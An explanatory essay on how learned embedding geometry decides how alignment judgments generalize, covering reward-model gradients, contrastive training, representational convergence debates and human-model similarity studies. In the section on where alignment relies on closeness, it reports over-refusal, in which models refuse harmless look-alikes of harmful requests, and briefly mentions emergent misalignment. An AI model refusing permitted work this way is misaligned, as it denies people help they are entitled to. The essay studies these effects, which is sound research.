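# Whose notion of similarity counts when AI alignment depends on learned embeddings

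## Similarity in embedding spaces and where alignment relies on it

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that an AI system uses to represent a text, an image, a person or some other item. The system computes with these vectors, so items whose vectors lie close together tend to get the same treatment, such as being returned for the same search query or given the same label by a classifier. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and in line with human values. Much of this work consists of collecting people's judgments on a limited number of examples and training a model on them, in the hope that it will also behave well in the far more numerous cases that nobody judged. Which of those cases a judgment affects depends in good part on the embedding geometry, meaning which vectors lie close together, which lie far apart, and along which directions they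 differ.

Researchers disagree about whose notion of similarity this geometry should follow. Some look to the structure of the world, some to human judgment in general, and some to the people a particular decision affects. Others argue that an embedding space contains no similarity until someone chooses how to measure it.

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a model represents three sentences as a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (4, −3). The inner product of a and b, written ⟨a, b⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries: 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Dividing this by the lengths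 of both vectors, each √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. The inner product of a and c is 12 − 12 = 0, so they are perpendicular. Doubling a to (6, 8) doesn't change its cosine similarity to b or c, because the measure ignores length. If every vector has length 1, the inner product equals the cosine similarity.

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.96 is high depends on the embedding space. In many models, unrelated items also have high cosine similarity, a pattern researchers call anisotropy.

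### How training places items near each other

Nobody types the coordinates in. They come out of training, and what the training consists of settles which items end up as neighbours.

A language model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a toy dataset to show how this task alone sorts words by meaning. Every sentence in the dataset paired an attribute, such as growing roots or hunting in groups, with an organism, such as a tulip or a shark. Nothing was labeled as a plant or an animal, but words that could complete the same sentences ended up with similar vectors. As a result, the animals grouped together, apart from the plants, and the mammals formed a smaller group among the animals. Their analysis also predicts that the distinctions that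 account for most of the pattern in the data emerge first in training.

For older word embedding models such as word2vec, the link between text and geometry is nearly exact. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) compares how often two words appear near each other with how often they would do so by chance. The measure is the actual rate minus the chance rate, divided by the average of the two. A pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts scores 0, and a pair that occurs together three times as often scores 1. Given enough dimensions, the inner product of two word vectors approximately equals this score, so closeness in such a space reflects which words the writers of the text put near each other.

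How often two months of the year occur together in text depends mostly on how far apart they fall in the calendar. From this, Karkada and colleagues derive that the vectors for the twelve months should form a circle, and they find that circle in both word embeddings and large language models. When they deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, the circle persisted at moderate embedding dimensions, because a great many other words vary with the season and still determine where the months lie relative to one another. So a developer who wants to remove a neighbourhood from the space can't count on doing it by deleting the sentences that seem to cause it.

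Models built to produce embeddings get an additional kind of training, called contrastive, which uses pairs of texts that belong together. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual pairs: the title and body of a web page, a question and its answer, a post and a comment on it, and two texts with the same label. For each text, the training procedure computes the cosine similarity to its partner and to some unrelated texts. It divides each similarity by a constant (the "temperature"), exponentiates the results, and calculates the partner's share of the total. The loss is minus the logarithm of that share, and training tries to lower it. For example, if the partner has similarity 0.8, a single unrelated text has 0.6, and the temperature is 0.1, the partner's share is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the unrelated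 text's similarity drops to 0.2, the share rises to 99.8% and the loss falls almost to zero. Repeated over millions of pairs, this training pulls partners together and pushes everything else apart. The method is still in use. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a model that goes through three stages of it, for use in retrieval, classification, clustering and semantic similarity.

The training pairs for such a model come from some procedure, such as swapping in synonyms or translating a sentence into another language and back. That procedure carries an implicit notion of similarity, since it treats its outputs as equivalent to its inputs. Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, proves that with many unrelated texts per example, the loss comes down to a measure of the gap between searching with the learned embedding and searching with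 the procedure's implicit similarity. Lowering the loss therefore brings the model closer to the notion of similarity set by whoever chose the pairs, whether or not they thought of it that way.

### Reward models and preference training

A reward model is trained on human preferences to score responses. Each training comparison contains a prompt, a response that a rater preferred and one that the rater rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating these labels as ground truth, since raters work under instructions, time pressure and a cultural context, and two reasonable raters may disagree. Developers usually start from an existing language model, the base model, and add a layer that turns its vector for the end of a response into a single number, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training then uses the Bradley–Terry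 model of choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Because the probability depends only on the difference, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the training as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the comparisons leave the reward underdetermined outside the region the data cover. Scores there must therefore depend on something other than the raters' preferences.

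Preference training uses the comparisons to change the model that people talk to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the result that this procedure approximates, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β sets the strength of the training, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. With β = 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 2.7. A shortcut omits the separate reward model and directly raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The language model then also acts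 as an implicit reward model, in which a response's score is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has grown.

### How one rating spreads to responses nobody rated

Take the simplest reward model, in which the base model's vectors stay fixed and training adjusts only the final layer. Write φ(x) for the vector of a response x and w for the weights of that layer. The score is

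r(x) = w·φ(x).

A rater prefers x⁺ to x⁻. Let σ be the probability that the reward model currently gives to this preference. The loss is −ln σ, and its gradient with respect to w, by the chain rule, is −(1 − σ)(φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)). Gradient descent moves w a small distance against the gradient, with a step size η:

w_new = w + η(1 − σ)(φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)).

Now pick any other response x′. Its vector has not moved, but w has, so its score changes by

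Δr(x′) = η(1 − σ)⟨φ(x′), φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)⟩.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression. The factor η(1 − σ) combines the step size, η, with how far the prediction was from the rater's choice, 1 − σ. It is the same for every response, so only the inner product differs between unseen responses. A response's score rises if its vector aligns better with the preferred response's vector than with the rejected one's, and falls if the reverse is true.

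For example, suppose φ(x⁺) = (1, 0), φ(x⁻) = (0, 1), η = 1, and w starts at (0, 0). Both responses score 0 at first, so σ = 0.5, and one step moves w to (0.5, −0.5). The table covers the rated pair and three responses that no rater has seen. All five vectors have length 1, so their inner products are also cosines.

| Response | Vector | Cosine with preferred | Cosine with rejected | Change in score |
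|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Rejected | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Unseen A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Unseen B | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Unseen C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

B's score rises the most, even more than that of the response the rater chose, although nobody rated B. It rises seven times as much as A's, even though A is more similar to the preferred response, because B's embedding points away from that of the rejected response. If preference training then used these scores with β = 1, and A and B started out equally probable, B would become about 1.8 times as probable as A.

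Suppose A and C are the same response, embedded by two different base models. The rater made the same judgment in both cases, but the response's score rose under one base model and fell under the other, so the direction of the change depended on the coordinates each model gave the response.

Repeating the comparison doesn't help either, because the ratio of A's increase to B's stays at one to seven. After the first step σ has risen to 0.73, so a second step on the same pair adds only 0.05 to A's score and 0.38 to B's, and later steps add less and less. A new comparison that involves A or B directly could correct their scores, but raters never compare the vast majority of responses.

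The inner product here acts as a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two items and so determines how much learning about one changes the prediction for the other. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) give the example of a household robot whose owner penalises it for stealing candy. The penalty is meant to extend to worse acts that the robot has not yet tried, and with a suitable kernel it does. A kernel that treated stealing candy as very similar to buying candy would extend the penalty to buying candy.

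So far, only the final layer has been trained, but developers often train the whole network, which changes the embeddings too. The same reasoning applies with gradients in place of embeddings. An item's gradient lists how much the model's output for that item would change if each parameter were nudged slightly. Two items count as similar if the same nudges move both outputs, and the inner product of their gradients measures this. (When only w can change, the gradient for x is φ(x), which gives the formula above.) This similarity function is called the empirical neural tangent kernel, and it changes during training because the gradients depend on the current parameters. Classical theory treats it as constant, but only for infinitely wide networks, so how much it changes in practice has to be measured. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022)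 tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved like learning with a kernel when the task was framed as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), which is about choosing training data, reports that the kernel drifts while its directional structure stays remarkably stable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the kernel between groups of prompts during safety fine-tuning and found that it held fairly steady. The geometry learned in pretraining therefore seems to keep influencing which items are affected by training on others, at least in runs like these.

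Razin and colleagues also tested their analysis with all parameters trainable. Their prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses as the preferred ones and four disagreeing responses as the rejected ones, trained reward models on the pairs, and then tested the models on paraphrases. Reward models with a separate scoring layer ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Implicit reward models, built from the same language models and trained on the same ratings, ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing. The two kinds of reward model differed in which responses counted as similar. According to the theory, an implicit reward also depends on which exact tokens two responses share, so raising the score of one way of agreeing can lower the score of another.

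### Where alignment work relies on closeness

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scoring responses, the case worked through above, almost literally as a matter of similarity. It says the common reward model predicts the probability that a text was close to a preferred text from the training comparisons. During RLHF, the reward model scores newly written responses and must rely mostly on this closeness.

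Refusals spread in much the same way. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals (a thousand such pairs in the runs of Lu and colleagues) and rely on similarity to extend the refusals to harmful requests not in the data. The model also refuses harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which is called over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that the harmless queries a model refused had higher cosine similarity to innocent phrasing from its harmful training examples than the queries it answered did. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a matching pattern in which gradients from harmful prompts line up better with refusing the look-alikes than with answering them. It is harder to say whether closeness also accounts for emergent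 misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code.

Embeddings can also group people's opinions, with no reward involved. An organisation that asks the public how an AI system should behave may receive thousands of comments, more than its staff can read. It can embed each comment, cluster the vectors (a standard use of embeddings, as Zhang and colleagues note) and summarise each cluster as one position. Comments that lie close together are then summarised as the same position, even if the people who wrote them disagree. For example, "raise the tax" and "do not raise the tax" might be grouped together because they share most of their words.

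Filtering acts even earlier, on the training data itself. Developers can embed a collection of documents, then remove near-duplicates and anything too close to known harmful examples. Suppose a harmful example has the embedding (1, 0) and developers remove everything with a cosine similarity to it above 0.7. Of the unseen items in the table, they would remove A and keep B. The developers chose the cutoff, but the embedding model determined which items were above it.

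In all these cases people contribute a preference, a refusal, a comment or a cutoff, and they can usually say why. The rater in the worked example said only that x⁺ was better than x⁻. The coordinates that turned this judgment into +0.1 for one response and +0.7 for another came from word statistics in a corpus, somebody's decision to pair questions with their answers, and a developer's choice of base model. Most of the people involved in producing those coordinates were trying to predict text or build a better search engine, and had no view on how a judgment about one response should affect another. This leaves open who or what decided that these items are close.

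## The view that capable models converge on one similarity structure

One answer is that the world itself determines which items are similar. A model that predicts text well, or recognises what is in a photograph, has to learn regularities in its data, and all the data record one reality. On this view, most differences between models are errors that shrink as the models improve. The similarity between two items then comes to depend on the items and hardly at all on who built the model.

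*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of this view. The hypothesis is that neural networks with different designs, training tasks and data are converging on a statistical model of the reality behind text and images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with text and images corresponding to the shadows that are all the prisoners can see.

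Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks had similar embedding geometries, while weaker models varied much more. They then used Wikipedia images and their captions to compare vision models with language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge because few arrangements work for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

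"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives a proof that models trained on different kinds of data converge in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of events, and each kind of observation, such as pictures or sentences, records every event exactly, with one picture and one sentence per event. A contrastive learner arrives at embeddings whose inner products equal, up to a constant, the logarithm of how often two observations occur close together relative to chance, much like the co-occurrence score behind word2vec. These frequencies are the same for pictures and sentences, so both learners end up with the same inner products. Real data on colours gave some support, since co-occurrence in text and in images produced roughly the same arrangement of colours, close to the one in human perception.

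*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) turns the hypothesis into a theorem and describes a text model with 109 million parameters, trained on the captions of 940 million web images. This model reached an alignment score of 0.184 with vision models, compared with 0.154 for the 72-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5. The text encoder of CLIP, which also learned from image captions, scored 0.124, so the kind of text can't fully explain the result, and the training method evidently still matters a great deal.

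If the hypothesis is true, similarity in a good embedding space is not specific to any developer or culture. In the earlier example, a response's score rose under one base model and fell under another because the models were immature. A rater's judgment would extend to other responses according to similarities that nobody chose, and anyone who objected to those similarities would be objecting to an accurate representation of the world.

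The evidence in 2024 was modest, though. The highest agreement between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

### Measuring whether two models agree

Researchers compare models' embeddings by looking at how the same items relate to one another in each space. Comparing coordinates directly makes no sense, since one model may use 768 numbers per item and another 4,096.

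The 0.16 score measures neighbour overlap. An item's overlap is the fraction of its k closest items in model A that are also among its k closest in model B, and the score is the average over all items. Huh and colleagues used k = 10, so on average an image and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours. With 1,024 image–caption pairs, chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models using every pair of items, near or far. For each model, it subtracts the average vector from all the vectors and puts the inner product of every pair into a table. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers, so it is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

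The two measures can diverge with as few as four items. Suppose two models each place dog, wolf, hammer and saw at the corners of a rectangle, with the animals on one short side and the tools on the other. Model A's rectangle measures 1 by 10 and model B's measures 9 by 10. The table gives each item's relation to dog, with inner products calculated relative to the rectangle's centre.

| Item | Distance in A | Distance in B | Inner product in A | Inner product in B |
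|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 25.25 | 45.25 |
| Wolf | 1 | 9 | 24.75 | 4.75 |
| Hammer | 10 | 10 | −24.75 | −4.75 |
| Saw | 10.05 | 13.45 | −25.25 | −45.25 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour overlap for k = 1 is 1. The CKA is 0.78 because "wolf" is very close to "dog" in A, but in B it is nearly as far from "dog" as "hammer" is.

This difference has a large effect on training. When only a model's final layer can change, training on one example changes another item's score in proportion to the inner product of their embeddings. An example that raises the score of dog by one point raises the score of wolf by 0.98 in A and by 0.10 in B. So two models can have the same neighbours for every item and still generalize very differently from the same judgment.

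### What the 2026 tests found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out two ways in which big models can get high similarity scores by chance. The first is through width, the number of entries in a vector. The CKA of two unrelated sets of embeddings rises as the number of entries grows relative to the number of items. The second is through depth. A network produces a vector at every layer, and researchers usually compare all the layers of one model with all the layers of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

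Their correction pairs the images with captions at random, recomputes the score (including the search for the best layers), and repeats this many times. The threshold for the top 5% of these scores becomes the new zero, while a perfect score stays at 1. With a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.25. In the example with the rectangles, there are 24 ways to pair up the items, and the average CKA over all of them is 0.47, so 0.78 is much less impressive than it seems.

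Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using the same 1,024 images and captions as the original work. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

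However, that comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these differences with a measure that is global but ignores distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. (Both rectangles have the same tree, two short sides and one long one.) All 204 pairs agreed more than chance would explain, on both trees and neighbours, and agreement generally grew with model size.

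They then gave a shared link full weight only if both models assigned it the same relative length. At a setting where a 10% mismatch cuts a link's weight to 0.39, 39% of the local agreement and 35% of the global agreement remained. At a setting ten times stricter, less than 6% of either remained. Some of this drop is automatic, since weights below 1 can only lower a score. It is more telling that agreement also grew less with model size as the requirement became stricter. Models seem to converge on relations much more than on distances, and the difference between 0.98 and 0.10 for the wolf came from the distances.

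Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection searched for neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million. When they compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of at least 0.35. The nearest item to a car in a small collection may be the only other car, whereas in a large one the vision model may find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. When they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the overlap held steady, so the broad categories do match. They also tested 55 language models and found that agreement with vision had levelled off among recent ones, at least when they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests.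 The coarseness matters for safety training, which often depends on fine distinctions, such as the one between killing a process and killing a person.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies to all of these studies. Its Lattice Representation Hypothesis orders tests of agreement by strength. Two models with identical distances must have identical neighbours, but models with identical neighbours can have different distances, as the rectangles show. On this account, Huh and colleagues claimed the strongest kind of agreement on evidence from one of the weakest tests, and the later studies conflict largely because they applied different tests. Shi and colleagues also find that about 88% of the tree links that two models share connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree result mostly repeats the neighbour result.

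They object mainly to the correction itself. The CKA of shuffled data depends on how evenly a layer spreads the items over its directions. If both rectangles had measured 1 by 10, the average over the 24 pairings would have been 0.34 instead of 0.47. The threshold for a best match follows the layer with the highest chance level, and if that level rises with model size as fast as the raw score does, the correction can erase a real trend. Among the LLaMA-1 models, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 before the correction to −0.85 after it. Among the Pythia models, it changed little, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four model families they tested.

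Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, though their evidence is thin in places. The LLaMA-1 family has only three sizes, too few for a significant trend. The results also depend on how the data are prepared. The original method clips extreme values before comparing vectors. When Shi and colleagues left out that step for the BLOOMZ models, the middle-layer trend for neighbour overlap, which was supposed to be the robust measure, flipped from 0.84 to −0.92.

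### From agreement to authority

If later work establishes full convergence, a developer could argue that the best explanation for the agreement among many independent models is that they all represent the same reality. The developer could then conclude that the models' shared similarity structure should determine how human judgments are extended to new cases.

But the models are hardly independent. Most large models learn from overlapping parts of the internet, so they can pick up the same mistakes. Koepke and colleagues say that such overlap would lead one to expect the coarse agreement they found, although they did not test this explanation. Huh and colleagues concede part of the point. They expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, but still to reproduce them. They add that AI researchers often aim for humanlike systems, which could also push models towards the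 same representations.

Comparing models also can't reveal what their shared structure represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this as the disjunction problem, a long-standing puzzle in the philosophy of mind. If every wolf in the training photos stands in snow, a vector that correlates with wolves correlates equally well with snow, or with "wolf or snow". Even if a thousand models shared that vector, their agreement wouldn't show which of these it represents.

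Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share a structure, but they trace it to patterns in how people experience the world and deny that it shows what reality is fundamentally like. The word for dragon sits near the words for serpent and monster in both English and Portuguese embeddings, even though dragons don't exist. Many philosophers hold that "good" and "ought" don't describe the world at all, or describe nothing fundamental in it. The data also reflect human perception, since cameras record the light that people can see and microphones record the sounds that they can hear.

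A defender of convergence could accept all this and reply that an aligned system should follow human experience. That is reasonable, but the authority then comes from people, who differ across cultures and as individuals.

A more basic difficulty would remain even if the models represented the world perfectly. In the idealised proof, similarity means occurring together more often than chance. Arson and firefighters occur together very often, so the ideal learner gives them a high inner product. Someone who penalises a system for helping with arson doesn't want the penalty to extend to firefighting. Alignment depends on which things deserve the same treatment, and an accurate record of which things occur together doesn't settle that.

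Agreement about dogs and cars may also not extend to values. Huh and colleagues' proof doesn't cover statements that are very hard to photograph, such as their example, "I believe in the freedom of speech". *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) leaves open whether concepts such as freedom and justice align across models as strongly as dog and chair. None of the convergence tests above measured moral or political concepts separately. One could test this directly by training models on text from different cultures, as Ramidi and Scharp suggest, and comparing their agreement on moral words with their agreement on words for objects.

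The nearest evidence is indirect and mixed. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that agreement between people and models on word meanings depends heavily on how concrete the words are, which suggests they may agree less on an abstract word like "justice". But *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) also compared people and models on 213 emotion words, and found that much the same model properties predicted agreement as for concrete concepts. Emotion words are abstract, but people with opposed politics can agree that dread is close to fear, so this result may not extend to words whose meaning is politically contested.

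Two other studies looked at models' answers to moral questions instead of their embeddings. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models reason morally in largely the same way across languages, with a strong utilitarian tendency, and that this reasoning doesn't consistently match the ethical outlook of the people who speak those languages. This is a kind of convergence, but on reasoning that many of those people would reject. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave leading models 116 moral vignettes and compared their answers with those of a representative sample of Americans. Each developer's larger models were further from the human answers than its smaller ones. The larger models could still be converging with one another, but models from different developers also differed systematically in how much weight they gave to values such as loyalty and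 fairness.

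## The view that human judgments of similarity are the standard

People easily tell arson from firefighting, although the two occur together, so human judgments of similarity could be the standard for a model's. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a model, judge the same things to be similar. If a household robot's judgments of similarity match its owner's, it will extend each penalty to new actions as the owner would have.

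Wynn and colleagues say representational alignment helps with learning values but is not sufficient. They care about how quickly a robot learns as well as how accurately, since its owner won't give feedback thousands of times and it shouldn't do harm while it learns.

### Collecting human similarity judgments

The simplest method is to ask people to rate how similar two items are. The average ratings fill a table with one row and one column per item. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe how psychologists turn such a table into a map on which similar items lie close together. Language models can answer the same questions. Their ratings of colours produce the colour wheel, and their ratings of musical notes produce a helix, because models, like people, rate notes an octave apart as unusually similar.

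One person's similarity rating of 70 may be another's 40. Triplet judgments avoid this problem because people decide only whether item A is more like B or more like C. In the odd-one-out version, people see three items and remove the one that fits least. Someone who removes the banjo from lion, tiger and banjo has judged that lion and tiger are more alike than lion and banjo, and more alike than tiger and banjo. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, take their human standard from 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. An algorithm then searches for vectors that reproduce the choices. It doesn't need every triplet. The 128 objects in their tests form 341,376 triplets, but if 30 dimensions can describe the objects, about 128 × 30 × log₂128 = 26,880 random triplets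 are enough.

Arranging items is even faster. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, use data from eight people who each had 45 minutes to place 100 images inside a circle, with similar images near each other. Each arrangement gives a distance for each of the 4,950 pairs of images.

Researchers often compare people with a model by ranking all the pairs from most to least similar, once for the people and once for the model, and correlating the two rankings. This Spearman correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical. Its weakness here is that it ignores how large the similarities are. The two rectangles of dog, wolf, hammer and saw in the previous section have a Spearman correlation of 1, although a lesson about dogs extends to wolves almost fully in one and hardly at all in the other. An alternative,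 Procrustes analysis, rotates, stretches and shifts one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures how much of the variation in the other set the fitted vectors explain.

Studdiford and colleagues used Procrustes analysis to compare 77 open models with people. Fine-tuning to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a close match. GPT-5.4 matched people less closely than some open models with much lower scores on capability benchmarks, while fastText, an old and comparatively small word embedding model, matched them notably well. Developers therefore can't count on greater capability alone to make a model's similarity judgments humanlike.

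### A teacher and a student with different kernels

Wynn and colleagues treat the person as a teacher and the AI system as a student, each with a kernel of their own. The teacher rates some actions. Teacher and student then each predict the rating of an action that has none, using Gaussian process regression, a standard method that bases predictions on similarity. The prediction is

ŷ = k*ᵀK⁻¹y,

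where y lists the ratings, k* lists the new action's similarity to each rated action, and K is the table of similarities among the rated actions. A rating counts for more if its action resembles the new one. Multiplying by the inverse of K discounts ratings that repeat one another, much as two statements from the same witness count for less than statements from two witnesses.

The student's error is the difference between the two predictions. Both use the same ratings, so the error comes entirely from the kernels.

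Take two rated actions, with ratings y₁ and y₂, that are equally similar to the new action. Call that similarity c, call the similarity between the rated actions s, and let every action have similarity 1 to itself. The formula then reduces to

ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + s).

Suppose the owner rates stealing candy at −10 and lying about it at −5, where 0 is neutral. The new action is shoplifting a coat. The table compares a student who shares the owner's kernel with two students who each get one similarity wrong by 0.3.

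| Student | c | s | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the owner's kernel | 0.6 | 0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Misjudges similarity to the new action | 0.3 | 0.5 | −3 | 3 |
| Misjudges similarity between the rated actions | 0.6 | 0.8 | −5 | 1 |

The same error does three times as much damage in c, the similarity between rated and unrated actions, as in s, the similarity between rated actions. An error in c changes the prediction directly, while s is added to 1 in the denominator, which reduces its effect. In both cases the prediction error grows as the student's kernel moves away from the owner's. Wynn and colleagues extend the result to any number of actions, under the strong simplification that all similarities of each kind are equal. A developer who checks a model's similarities only among the cases people have already judged would miss the more harmful errors.

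They also estimate how far apart two kernels are when their correlation is ρ. If the entries of both have standard deviation σ, the typical difference between matching entries is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 1.1σ at a correlation of 0.4 and still 0.45σ at 0.9, so the difference shrinks mostly when the correlation is already high.

This definition of error assumes that the teacher's values follow the teacher's sense of similarity. But someone may find murder and killing in self-defence quite similar and still judge them very differently. A student with the same kernel as that person would have zero error by this measure and still get the person's view wrong. How often this happens is an empirical question, so the experiment with real ratings is worth more than the derivation.

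### Fifty actions and ten values

Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, adapted from a dataset of moral situations. The actions range from stealing a quarter from a storekeeper to wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Two hundred people rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs, with more than 20 judgments per pair. Another 200 rated the individual actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, such as morality, honesty and loyalty, with 20 people per scale. The researchers also obtained similarities for the same pairs from sixteen embedding models and four GPT models. GPT-4's similarities were closest to the human ones, with a Spearman correlation of 0.40, and the lowest correlation was 0.06.

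Wynn and colleagues then used each model's similarities as the kernel of a simple learning program. During learning, the program could take only 25 of the 50 actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it picked one of ten randomly selected actions and received the human rating plus some noise. Its selection rule favoured actions with high predicted ratings but left room for trying uncertain ones. In the test phase, it chose another 1,000 times from the other 25 actions, with no feedback. Any action with a rating below 50 counted as bad. They ran this experiment 100 times per model.

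For morality, programs with more humanlike kernels did much better on the unseen actions. The table gives the correlations, with alignment measured over different sets of pairs.

| Pairs used to measure alignment | Correlation with average rating | Correlation with number of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Both actions from the learning phase | 0.50 | −0.49 |
| One action from each phase | 0.77 | −0.77 |

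The last row fits the theory, since similarity between rated and unrated actions predicted success best. Results for eight of the other nine values were in the same direction. The exception was difficulty, where humanlike kernels brought no benefit, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find difficult.

The results on safety during learning are weaker than the work's summary suggests. For morality, more humanlike kernels came with slightly more bad actions in the learning phase (a correlation of 0.14), and the same was true of compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad actions had ratings just under 50, while severely bad ones became rarer. This is a reasonable defence, but it also means the count of bad actions was a poor measure of harm.

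Their p-values, mostly below 0.0001, also need careful interpretation. A correlation of 0.14 across 20 models would be nowhere near significant, so the calculation presumably treats the 100 runs of each model as separate data points. Many of the models are also closely related. Two further tests partly make up for these weaknesses. When Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones, performance improved for every model. They also compared a kernel made from the human similarities with a nonsense kernel based on the length of each description. On unseen actions, the program made about 18 bad moral choices in 1,000 with the human kernel and 438 with the nonsense kernel.

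Even with the human kernel, a program learning compassion made 410 bad choices in 1,000, although some of these may have been unavoidable if few of the available actions were compassionate. In simulations with artificially corrupted similarities, programs below a certain level of alignment did worse than one that used no similarities and treated every action separately.

This setup differs greatly from a modern AI system. The kernels stayed fixed, whereas developers often train the whole network. There were only 50 actions, all from one category of moral situation, and all the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models choose actions directly, based on a list of earlier ratings. Most of these models averaged less than one bad action per run, and representational alignment had a correlation of only 0.1 with the average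 rating. Chat models have already had extensive training on what people consider acceptable, so the task was probably too easy for them.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) fills part of the gap. Researchers trained language models on one value and measured the effect on many others. Vectors taken from a model's activations as it applied each value predicted these side effects reasonably well. Grouping 266 values by such vectors was also better than existing lists of AI values at predicting which ones would change together. This supports the premise that similarity influences how training on one value affects others. However, these predictions relied on similarity in the model's own representations, so training on one value will affect others the way people want only if that similarity resembles their own notion of it.

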